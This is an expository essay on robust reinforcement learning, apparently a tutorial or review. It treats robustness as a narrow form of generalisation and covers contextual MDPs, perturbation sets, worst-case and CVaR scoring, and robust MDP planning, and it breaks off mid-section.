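# Robustness in reinforcement learning as a narrow form of generalisation

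## What robustness and generalisation mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The part of the program that makes the decisions is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the *state*) and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the total reward over an *episode*, one run of the task from start to finish. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of policies that keep working when the environment differs somewhat from the one used in training. Generalisation is the wider subject of how policies perform in situations that training did not include.

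Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The standard goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return

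$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

over an episode that ends at step $H$. Only one $T$ and one $\rho$ appear here. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that much of the field has also tested its policies in exactly the environment where it trained them, something that would count as an elementary mistake elsewhere in machine learning.

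### Small changes to a game

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed how much this habit can hide in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote their own version of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, so that they could alter the board before play. The player moves along a grid, earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies. Their agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that uses the last four screen frames to estimate the return from each available move, then takes the move with the highest estimate. It played well on the ordinary board, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude when they filled in a single line segment, even though this left it at least as close to finishing the level.

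Witty and colleagues had not searched for a damaging change. In a wider set of trials, they filled in one to four random segments or moved the player's starting position. The agent mostly stood still, often until the episode ended, without crossing a single segment. Its network overestimated future reward throughout. The altered boards were playable, since agents trained directly on boards with filled segments averaged 77% of the ordinary score, and agents trained with random starting positions averaged 90%. More varied experience helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random moves collected almost twice the baseline agent's reward on the altered boards, whereas training until the score stopped rising made performance there slightly worse.

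That evidence came from one game and one family of networks. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several algorithms on many Atari games with changes that should make the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle while the ball travelled towards the agent. They also had more than a hundred people practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version. People scored higher after the change in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half its score in 10 of them, though its average over a larger set of variations was still above human level. The Pong result has a fairly clear explanation. Agents learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which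 normally follows the ball, and freezing the paddle removes that cue. The finding concerns agents trained from scratch on one game each. For these agents, how large a change seems to a person is a poor guide to how much their scores will fall.

### Context

To compare changes like these, researchers usually describe them using *context*, the parameters that determine which version of an environment the agent faces during an episode. For a walking robot, the state is the position and speed of its joints, the actions are motor torques, and the reward is forward progress. The friction of the floor is a context parameter. From the same posture, the same torque produces a step on concrete and a slip on ice, so the transition function differs between the two floors even though the available states and actions are the same.

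A *contextual MDP* represents all the versions as a family of MDPs $M_c = (S, A, T_c, R_c, \rho_c)$, one for each context $c$, with a distribution $p(c)$ over contexts. The MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on $c$. The filled segment in Amidar changes $\rho_c$, and the frozen paddle in Pong changes $T_c$. Moving a goal from the agent's left to its right would change $R_c$. Kirk and colleagues require the context to stay fixed within an episode. They also allow contexts with no physical meaning, such as the random seed from which a game generates a level.

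Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, used this device to test which changes harm performance. They built a library of standard environments with adjustable contexts, including a robot-control task whose ground can behave like grass, concrete or ice. In one experiment they trained an agent on the ordinary version of Pendulum, a task long regarded as solved, in which a motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there. They then varied one parameter at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. Changing the limits on starting angle and starting speed made almost no difference, but changing gravity, the rod's length, its maximum speed or the simulation's time step often ruined performance. Lowering the maximum speed did little harm until it fell below about 0.7 of its usual value, and then did a great deal, whereas performance declined gradually with a longer or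 shorter rod. A 30% change can therefore barely matter for one parameter and bring another close to the point where performance drops sharply.

### Simulators and zero-shot tests

Most of this matters in practice because of simulators, programs that compute what an environment would do next. Deep reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, and trials on a physical robot are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers commonly train a policy in simulation and then move it to the robot. No simulator captures every physical detail. The *sim-to-real gap* is the mismatch between the simulator and the physical world, and the loss of performance that results. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a longstanding challenge in robotics and lists several ways to address it: randomising the simulated physics, modelling motors and time delays more faithfully, and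 letting the policy adapt while it runs. The simulator supplies one set of contexts and the physical world supplies another, and a policy trained in the first has to work in the second.

A test is *zero-shot* if the policy meets a new context without further training there and without data collected there beforehand. The policy may still have a memory and adjust to what it observes during the episode. For example, a walking policy can shorten its stride when its feet slip on ice, but the test is not zero-shot if the policy first gets an hour of practice on the ice with updates to its network. Kirk and colleagues defend this restriction because learning in the new context can be too slow or unsafe, and a system that needs an expensive safety audit would need another one after every update to the policy.

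### Robustness as a subcategory

Benjamins and colleagues write that robustness "can be seen as a subcategory of generalization" in which researchers usually keep the variations in context small and aim to "avoid failures due to exceptions on a single task". Kirk and colleagues had earlier made a similar claim, describing robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation that uses worst-case optimisation to address one form of error in the model of the environment.

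The two statements agree on the conclusion but pick out different features. Benjamins and colleagues begin with the size of the variations. Kirk and colleagues do not mention size, and identify robust reinforcement learning by how it scores a policy. These features are independent. An engineer could vary the floor's friction by 1% and report the average return, or vary it from ice to rubber and report the worst return. A good deal of confusion about "robust" policies comes from treating the two features as one.

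Width is the range of contexts that count, from a narrow band around one environment to a broad family. Strictness is how returns in different contexts combine into one score. Writing $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the two most common scores are

$$\text{average: } \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[J(\pi, c)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \; \min_{c}\, J(\pi, c).$$

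Suppose a brisk walking policy earns 100 on concrete, 90 on grass and 10 on ice, while a cautious shuffle earns 65, 60 and 55. If the three floors are equally common, the brisk policy has the better average, about 67 against 60, but the shuffle has the better worst case, 55 against 10. If ice instead appears in only one episode in a thousand, the average favours the brisk policy even more, but the worst case stays the same because it ignores how likely each context is. In their review *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason that worst-case solutions tend to be overly conservative. Ignoring probabilities is an advantage when nobody knows them, or when one fall destroys the robot.

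Robust reinforcement learning usually considers a narrow range of environments and applies a strict standard. In its classical form, as Chen and colleagues write it, it starts from a *nominal environment*, the single environment around which the method allows variation, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst transition model in a set of alternatives. Work on broad transfer usually covers a wider range, with hundreds of game levels or body shapes, and applies a more lenient standard by reporting the mean. Its underlying ideal is stricter, though. Benjamins and colleagues define an optimal policy for a contextual MDP as one that earns the best possible return in every context, which is a stronger requirement than a good worst case. They add that such a policy need not exist, and they measure the average shortfall from it.

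It is hard to combine a broad family of environments with a strict score when the policy cannot observe the context, as a toy example from Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, shows. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A policy that cannot observe the context can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, for an expected reward of one half, while a policy that can observe it earns 1 every time. The best actions seldom conflict this sharply in a narrow set of contexts, so a single fixed way of behaving can work for all of them. They often do in a wide set, and then the context-blind policy that scores best under a strict measure is whichever mediocre one is least bad everywhere. Biedenkapp, a co-author of *Contextualize Me*, therefore argues that worst-case training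 lowers average performance, that training on a random mixture of environments gives behaviour that is good on average but often suboptimal in each, and that doing well in every environment requires a policy with access to the context.

Some current definitions of robustness make it harder to treat as a narrow form of generalisation. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) collected definitions from the literature, found that most of them centred on uncertainty about how the environment behaves, and proposed including uncertainty in everything the agent receives. Chen and colleagues go further and aim for reliability under diverse disruptions and their combinations, including delayed signals and changes in the appearance of objects. These definitions increase the number of things that may vary but don't specify how far each may vary, so a method can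 satisfy them and still be narrow in the sense of Benjamins and colleagues. But a policy that has to cope with altered physics, delayed signals and repainted objects all at once faces a fairly broad family of environments by any ordinary standard, and its robustness is then hard to distinguish from general transfer.

### Origins in control theory

The narrow and strict combination came from engineering. Control theory designs the feedback rules that hold a ship on course or a motor at speed, and it has always had to work from imperfect models. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, dates the relevant branch, H-infinity control, to a conference paper that Zames presented in 1979. Zames considered the sensitivity function $S$ of a feedback system, which gives, for each frequency $\omega$, how strongly a disturbance at that frequency shows up in the output. The proposal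 was to choose the controller that makes the peak of this function as low as possible:

$$\|S\|_\infty = \sup_{\omega} |S(i\omega)|.$$

A low peak means a weak response at every frequency, including the one at which an oscillating disturbance would do the most harm. Kwakernaak likens the design problem to a game against nature, in which the designer wants the best protection from the worst disturbance. A controller that satisfies a closely related bound tolerates errors in the model, keeping the true system stable as long as it lies within a stated distance of the nominal one. Kwakernaak also warns that if a system is stable without control, and remains stable under every expected perturbation, the controller with the most robust stability is the one that does nothing. This warning applies well beyond control theory.

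In 2000 Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez credit them with the first use of the term. Their starting point was that a modelling error can pass for a disturbance. If the real pendulum is heavier than the simulated one, it departs from the predicted path as though an unseen hand were pushing it. So they trained two policies together, an actor that chooses the control input $u$ and a *disturber* that chooses a push $w$. In state $x$ both play for the quantity

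$$q = r(x, u) + \beta \|w\|^2,$$

which the actor tries to maximise over time and the disturber to minimise. The second term puts a price $\beta$ (the square of $\gamma$ in their notation) on pushing, since a hard push adds to the very total that the disturber wants to reduce. Set the price too low and the game has no solution. On a simplified, linear pendulum, where H-infinity theory gives the exact answer, the two learned policies came very close to it.

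If a disturber follows a fixed rule for choosing $w$ from the state, the pendulum and the rule together form another environment with a different transition function, and so another context. This context stays fixed for the whole episode even though the disturber pushes at every instant, so robustness to the disturber is still a subcategory of generalisation.

In their main test, a full swing-up in simulation, Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and a standard one on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then changed these to 3 kilograms and 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, while the standard controller failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller did better, reaching the top in fewer swings. Because the test used only one altered pendulum, it shows that the idea can work but doesn't show how often. The result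 also fits a little awkwardly with the description of robustness as a matter of small variations, since the mass tripled and the friction coefficient rose thirtyfold. Perhaps "small" in the sentence from Benjamins and colleagues is better read as referring to the change of task, which was small here because the agent still had one rod to lift by the same means.

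## How a robust method states what may vary

Whether tripling a pendulum's mass counts as a small change depends on how one measures it. The designer of a robust method has to choose this measure before training, because it helps determine which altered environments the method prepares for. A full specification has five parts: a nominal environment, where the perturbation enters, a distance that measures how far an altered environment or signal is from the nominal one, a *perturbation budget* that limits this distance, and a rule for when the perturbation may change. Together they define the *perturbation set*, which contains all the altered environments or signals that the method allows for.

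For a walking robot, the nominal environment might be a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8. Suppose the perturbation changes only this coefficient, which then stays fixed throughout an episode. If the distance is the difference between coefficients and the budget is 0.2, the perturbation set contains every floor with a coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. If the designer instead lets the friction change at every step, the problem is much harder with the same budget, because the floor can turn slippery just as the robot puts its weight on one foot.

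Chen and colleagues write their test conditions in a similar form, as lists that give a source, a factor, a mode, a magnitude, a resampling rule, an optional schedule and a random seed. The source is where the change enters, and the factor is the quantity that changes, such as friction. The mode is how the software picks a value, whether at random, by hand or by searching for one that harms the policy. Each list describes one test condition, whereas a perturbation set can contain infinitely many environments.

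### Where a perturbation enters

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, organise the entry points by adding *disruptors* to the usual loop between agent and environment. Their software offers more than sixty simulated tasks, mostly involving robots, and lets a researcher switch on one disruptor or several. At each step, the observation disruptor $D_s$ alters the state that the agent sees, the agent chooses an action, and the action disruptor $D_a$ alters that action on its way to the environment. The environment disruptor can replace the nominal transition function $T_0$ with another function $T$. One step then runs

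$$\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

The observation disruptor can also alter the reward signal that the agent receives. Gu and colleagues count time delays as observation errors too, but Chen and colleagues give timing an entry point of its own, since a delay can affect commands and the control rate as well as the sensors. That makes five entry points, which look like this on a walking robot:

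| Entry point | Physical example | A natural unit for the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A headwind pushes against the body | Force or wind speed |
| Action | A worn motor delivers 90% of the requested torque | Share of the torque |
| Observation | A joint sensor reads two degrees too high | Degrees |
| Reward | A faulty speed gauge overstates forward progress | Reward per step |
| Timing | Commands reach the motors 20 milliseconds late | Milliseconds |

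A false reward signal causes harm during learning. An ordinary trained policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so a fault in the speed gauge used to compute the reward doesn't change how the robot walks. During training, however, the same fault could cause the robot to learn to lurch in a way that produces high readings but little progress. The environment disruptor can also change the true reward function, but that gives the robot a different task.

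Action perturbations can be rewritten as changes in the dynamics. If a disruptor replaces action $a$ with $\tilde{a}$ with probability $\nu(\tilde{a} \mid s, a)$, the agent in effect faces the transition function

$$T_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}} \nu(\tilde{a} \mid s, a)\, T_0(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}).$$

If a robot's motor delivers only 90% of the requested torque, the robot moves differently, but its next state still depends only on its current state and action. Delays break this Markov property unless the designer adds the pending commands to the state. If commands take three steps to reach the motors, two robots in the same posture can receive the same new command and move differently because different earlier commands are still on their way. Observation errors are difficult for another reason, because their effect depends on how the policy responds to a wrong reading.

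### Distance and budget

The disruptor scheme specifies where a perturbation enters but not how large it is. In one example, Gu and colleagues lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. In another, they add a second robot arm that obstructs the first. The distance and the budget keep a perturbation set narrow.

For a signal, such as a list of sensor readings $x$, the usual budget is a bound on a norm. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as

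$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $x'$ is the altered list and $p$ selects the norm. Take a robot with ten joint sensors and a budget of 1. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, every sensor may be wrong by up to one degree at once. Under $L_1$, the ten errors may add up to one degree. Under $L_0$, which counts altered entries, a single sensor may report anything at all. An attacker with such a budget looks for the permitted $x'$ that changes the network's output most. Schott and colleagues also describe the reverse search, for the smallest alteration that changes the output at all.

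A single $\epsilon$ makes little sense when some readings are angles and others are speeds. For random noise, Chen and colleagues' remedies include scaling the error in each reading by that reading's usual spread.

Distances between transition models are less intuitive because they compare probability distributions. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence among the possible choices, and much theoretical work uses total variation. Suppose that, in a simulator with no randomness, a slightly slicker floor makes a foot land one millimetre further forward. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so here it is one millimetre. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any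 event. Here it is 1, its maximum, because the nominal model gives the old landing point a probability of 1 and the altered model gives it 0. The KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. Here it is infinite, and so exceeds any finite KL budget, because the altered model produces an outcome that the nominal model gives a probability of 0.

The nominal environment can also sit at one end of the set. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot faces gravity that ranges from the ordinary 9.81 metres per second squared to about twice that. Every perturbation makes the robot heavier, so success across the whole range doesn't show that a policy can cope with weaker gravity.

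The mathematics does not determine the budget. An engineer who has weighed a robot to within 5% can justify allowing 5% for its mass, but few quantities come with such a measurement. According to Xu and colleagues, how to choose a suitable set and how to update it as data arrive are open problems.

### When the perturbation may change

Chen and colleagues' software can redraw a perturbation at every step, hold it for an episode or keep it fixed throughout. It can also change the perturbation on a schedule, such as a gradual ramp, or apply it at intervals, such as an occasional shove. The timing of a perturbation can matter as much as its size. If a joint sensor has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one degree at every step, the average of 100 readings of a stationary joint is typically wrong by about a tenth of a degree. With a constant error of one degree for the whole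 episode, the average is still wrong by one degree.

A policy with memory can adjust to a persistent perturbation during the episode. If the friction is different at every step, the agent can learn little about the next slip from past ones. Many planning methods go further and let the worst transition model vary independently from one state to another. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, makes the worst case easier to compute.

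It also matters whether the agent encountered the perturbations in training. Gu and colleagues separate *in-training* evaluation, where the disruptor acts during both training and testing, from *post-training* evaluation, where it acts only during testing. Both can use the same perturbation set, but the first tests whether an agent can learn to handle a disturbance it has practised with, and the second tests whether a policy can handle one it never encountered in training.

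### Mean, CVaR and minimum

After choosing the perturbation set, the designer still has to combine a policy's many returns into one score. The usual choices are the mean and the minimum. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between them. It is the average return over the worst cases, which make up a given fraction of the total.

Take five transition models, all equally likely, with the nominal model first. Each entry below is a policy's expected return in one model.

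| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | CVaR, worst 40% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 20 | 83 | 57.5 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 75 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 75 |

The worst 40% of five models is two models. For policy A these are models 4 and 5, which average 57.5, and for policy B they average 75.5. Policy A has the better mean by about 5 points, but policy B has the better CVaR by 18 and the better minimum by 55, so the ranking depends on which measure is used. Policy B has the better CVaR for every fraction below 74%.

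These three scores differ only in how much the weights on the five models may change. Suppose an opponent can change the weights, which start at 0.2 each, to make a policy's weighted average as low as possible. If no weight may exceed 0.5, the opponent puts 0.5 on each of the policy's two worst models, which gives the worst-40% average. If no weight may exceed 0.2, the opponent can change nothing, and the result is the mean. With no limit, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst model, which gives the minimum. CVaR is thus a worst case with a limit on the probabilities. Xu and colleagues call problems of this kind *distributionally robust*, meaning that the unknown is the probability distribution over models. They note that this approach tends to give less conservative policies than an unrestricted worst case.

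The mean depends on the weights, which are often guesses. If model 5 has a probability above about 27%, with the other four still equally likely, policy B has the better mean too. The minimum depends entirely on which models the designer includes in the set, so a small change to the set can reverse a worst-case comparison. If a slightly smaller budget excludes model 5, policy A's minimum rises from 20 to 95, above policy B's 76, and policy A is then better on all three scores.

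The "cases" in CVaR can be single episodes instead of models. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use episodes because the return of an episode is easy to calculate, while the expected return from every possible state is hard to estimate. Their training method maximises the ordinary expected return on condition that the worst episodes average at least a set amount. They also prove that the CVaR over episodes is never higher than the CVaR over the expected returns from different starting states, since each expected return averages out the bad luck in individual episodes. A high CVaR over episodes therefore guarantees a high CVaR over starting states, but it guarantees nothing about altered models, because all the episodes come from the training environment.

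In practice, robust methods are often scored less strictly than the word "robust" suggests. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR, worst-case and average scores as possible measures, but usually report performance in the environment where the policy will operate.

### Adversaries as contexts

Adversarial methods make it harder to class robustness as a subcategory of generalisation. Kirk and colleagues treat a context as fixed for a whole episode, but an *adversary*, a procedure that picks perturbations to lower the agent's return, often picks a new perturbation at every step.

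As with Morimoto and Doya's disturber, the solution is to treat the adversary's whole rule for choosing perturbations as the context. In the formula for $T_\nu$ above, $\nu$ is such a rule, and each choice of $\nu$ gives one fixed transition function. For example, if an adversary swaps left for right whenever a wheeled robot comes near a wall, the result is a robot whose steering is reversed near walls, which is a valid context.

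This also covers random noise, where the context is the distribution of the noise and the individual draws are ordinary randomness in the transitions. If the adversary has a memory, or learns during the episode, one can add its memory to the state and treat its learning rule as the context. If it learns only between episodes, each episode has a different context. An adversary that alters observations fits Kirk and colleagues' definition, where the context may affect what the agent observes, but not Benjamins and colleagues' definition, where the context affects only transitions, rewards and starting states.

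An attack that uses the agent's own network to find the most harmful perturbation is a harder case, because it follows a different rule for each agent and so isn't one context that all agents share. The worst-case score still includes it, since the attack on any given agent is one of the permitted rules and the score is the minimum over all of them. An average over contexts has no comparable way to include it.

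So robustness to adversaries fits inside the contextual MDP, but the context becomes much harder to describe. An adversary that can push left, push right or do nothing on each square of a 100-square grid has $3^{100}$ possible rules, about $5 \times 10^{47}$, whereas the context for floor friction is one number. The rules also lack a physical meaning, like the seed of a generated game level. Floors with similar friction usually require similar walks, but adversary networks with similar-looking weights may push differently.

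It is also unclear what probability distribution over adversaries would be reasonable, and without one the mean and CVaR over contexts are undefined. This is a good reason to use the minimum when studying adversaries. Kirk and colleagues make a related point about multiplayer games. Treating the other players as part of the environment's dynamics is mathematically equivalent, but researchers tend to use quite different methods for these games because they know that the variation comes from other players.

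Biedenkapp prefers to drop the requirement that context stay fixed. On this view, some contexts come from outside the agent and can change abruptly during an episode, as when a delivery robot leaves a paved path for the grass. Others, such as the robot's battery charge, result from the agent's own behaviour and change gradually. This describes physical conditions more closely than a fixed context does. However, an adversary that watches the robot fits neither description well, because it is outside the agent but its pushes depend on what the agent does.

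None of these complications arises for changes in physical parameters. Gu and colleagues describe robustness to environment shifts as "a slight generalization to unseen tasks or environments", which agrees with Benjamins and colleagues' account. The classification is correct for adversaries that act at every step, but not very informative, because almost any disturbance counts as a context once whole rules of behaviour are allowed as contexts.

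### Small budgets and large losses

Ying and colleagues found that false sensor readings and changes in the dynamics can reduce return in similar ways, even though false readings leave the physical world unchanged and changes in the dynamics leave the readings accurate. Their analysis uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$ just below 1, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted return from that state on. The *value function range* $\hat{V}$ is the difference in value between the best and worst states under a given policy in the nominal environment.

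Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest total variation distance between the nominal and altered transition probabilities for any state and action. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with the true reading and with the false one. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the change in expected return satisfies

$$|\Delta J_{\text{transition}}| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_T \hat{V}, \qquad |\Delta J_{\text{observation}}| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_\pi \hat{V} + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

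Both perturbations can divert the agent into a worse state, and $\hat{V}$ limits the return lost to one diversion. The extra term for observations covers the immediate reward lost by taking a wrong action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\hat{V} = 10$ and both distances at 0.01, the transition bound is 19.8 and the observation bound is 11.9, where the highest possible return is 100. The actual losses may be much smaller than these bounds and may differ from each other.

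The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, reflects how errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it begins on its feet, and in the nominal environment it never falls in an episode of 1,000 steps. A perturbation adds a 1% chance of falling at each step. If a fall ends the episode, the expected return drops from 1,000 to about 100. If the robot gets straight up again and loses only one point per fall, the expected return is about 990. The perturbation is the same size in both cases, but $\hat{V}$ differs because it measures how much worse it is to have fallen than to be upright.

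For observations, there is a further gap between the budget and its effect, because the bound depends on $\varepsilon_\pi$, the shift in the policy's actions, and not directly on the size of the sensor error. Suppose a policy steps left when a tilt reading is below zero and right when it is above. If the true reading is 0.001, an error of −0.002 reverses the action, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 1. If a policy ignores the tilt sensor, $\varepsilon_\pi$ stays at 0 however large the error is. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a robot policy that follows written instructions using camera images. Their strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its nominal level, while a change in brightness seven times as large barely reduced it.

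The transition bound has a weakness because it measures change by total variation distance. Ying and colleagues tested their policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Any change in a robot's mass that alters its motion therefore gives a distance of 1, so the bound is the same for an extra gram as for an extra tonne. They found that performance fell further as the mass moved away from its usual value. They regard this as agreeing with their theorem, which it does, but the theorem cannot explain why a larger change did more harm.

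A low $\hat{V}$ can mean that the policy recovers well from bad states or that it does poorly in every state. Ying and colleagues found that two of the weaker training algorithms produced policies that lost little performance when the mass or the observations changed, and they attribute this to a low value function range. Kwakernaak's warning about the controller that does nothing applies to these policies, and a small loss is hard to interpret without the nominal return. On a simulated running robot, the two algorithms had nominal returns of about 900, compared with roughly 3,700 for the method Ying and colleagues proposed.

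## Planning for the worst transition model near the nominal one

Ying and colleagues' bounds limit how much a given policy can lose when the transition model changes. A *robust MDP* brings in the uncertainty set earlier, when the planner is still choosing the policy. It is an MDP with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of transition models in place of a single one, and the goal is the highest worst-case return:

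$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, T), \qquad J(\pi,T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The policy is fixed first, and the minimum then selects the model in which that policy does worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper, but the version in general use comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. This is a planning method, in which the planner computes a policy from a given nominal model and rewards, without trial and error.

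### A choice between two routes

Suppose a courier has to choose between two routes. The short one crosses a bridge that is sometimes closed. It gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, so its nominal value is 8.5. The long route gives a reward of 7 for certain in the nominal model, although the courier could conceivably arrive late and receive 5. An ordinary planner takes the short route.

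Suppose an adversary can move up to $d$ of probability from each route's good outcome to its bad one. This lowers the short route's value by 30 per unit of probability moved and the long route's by 2, so the worst-case values are $8.5 - 30d$ and $7 - 2d$. They are equal when $d$ is about 0.054. Below that, the short route is the robust choice, and above it, the long route is. At $d = 0.1$ the values are 5.5 and 6.8. By taking the long route, the courier gets 1.5 less if the nominal model is right and 1.3 more if the worst case is. Whether the long route is the better choice depends on how likely the worst case is, which the max-min objective does not include.

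The budget $d$ in this example is a total variation distance. For a nominal distribution $p_0$ over next states and an altered distribution $p$, the three distances from the previous section are

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - p_0(s')|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')}, \qquad W = \min_{\kappa} \sum_{x,y} \kappa(x,y)\, d(x,y).$$

In the Wasserstein distance $W$, $\kappa(x,y)$ is the amount of probability that moves from state $x$ to state $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is how far apart the states are. The minimum runs over every way of turning $p_0$ into $p$. An uncertainty set contains every distribution whose distance from $p_0$ is within the budget.

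The choice of distance between transition models can change the decision. For the Wasserstein row in this table, the distance between two outcomes is the difference between their rewards.

| Distance | Budget at which the long route becomes the better choice | Worst-case chance of a closed bridge at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.054 | 10.4% |
| KL divergence | 0.021 | 10% |
| Wasserstein | 3.5 | 16.7% |

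Under the KL divergence, the long route keeps its full value of 7 because the nominal model gives a late arrival a probability of 0. Under the Wasserstein distance, each point of budget takes one point off either route, so the short route stays ahead until well after the long route has reached its minimum of 5. The three budgets have different units, but the values in the last column are comparable, and they show that the Wasserstein planner tolerates a much less reliable bridge.

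All three rows depend on which outcomes we assume each route can have. If the adversary could also impose the −20 outcome on the long route, that route's worst-case value under total variation would be $7 - 27d$, and it would become the better choice only at $d = 0.5$.

### The robust Bellman equation

When there are many decisions, an outcome matters both for its immediate reward and for the state it leaves the agent in. Ordinary planning deals with this through the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

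$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T_0(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

The robust version adds a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is the set of distributions over next states that the adversary may use after action $a$ in state $s$. *Value iteration* solves the equation by repeated substitution:

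1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ with the lowest expected total of reward and discounted next value.
3. Set the state's new value to the highest of these worst-case totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then choose in each state the action with the highest total.

With a total variation budget, step 2 moves probability from the best next states to the worst one. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 sweeps.

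Suppose a robot is either upright or fallen, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no further reward after a fall. A stride earns 2 and has a nominal 5% chance of causing a fall, while a shuffle earns 1.3 and has a nominal 0% chance. The designer knows less about striding, so the adversary may add 10 percentage points to the stride's chance of a fall but only 2 to the shuffle's. The stride is worth more in the first sweep, at 2 against 1.3, and stays ahead through the fifth, at 6.28 against 6.24. In the sixth, the shuffle overtakes it, at 6.84 against 6.80, because the future reward that a fall would forfeit is now large enough for the stride's extra risk to outweigh its higher immediate reward. The value of being upright settles at 11.0.

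A robot that always strides has a nominal value of 13.8 and a worst-case value of 8.5. A robot that always shuffles has a nominal value of 13.0 and a worst-case value of 11.0. Shuffling, the robust policy, therefore lowers the nominal value by 0.8 and raises the worst-case value by 2.5.

Grand-Clément proves that, under fairly mild conditions on the set, a robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for one particular transition model, the most damaging one in the set. Here, that is the model in which the robot's stride fails 15% of the time and its shuffle fails 2% of the time. Robust planning does not reward a policy for doing better when the actual environment is easier than this model. One way to address this is to minimise *regret*, the shortfall from the best return achievable in each model.

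In exchange, the planner gets a guarantee that can be based on data. Suppose an engineer estimates the transition probabilities from past records and uses the statistical margins of error to build the uncertainty set. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the policy's true return has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than the worst-case value the planner computed. The guarantee covers a changed environment only if the set contains that environment too.

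### Why the adversary gets a separate choice in every state

Step 2 of value iteration treats each state and action separately. The result is a true worst case only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of these separate choices:

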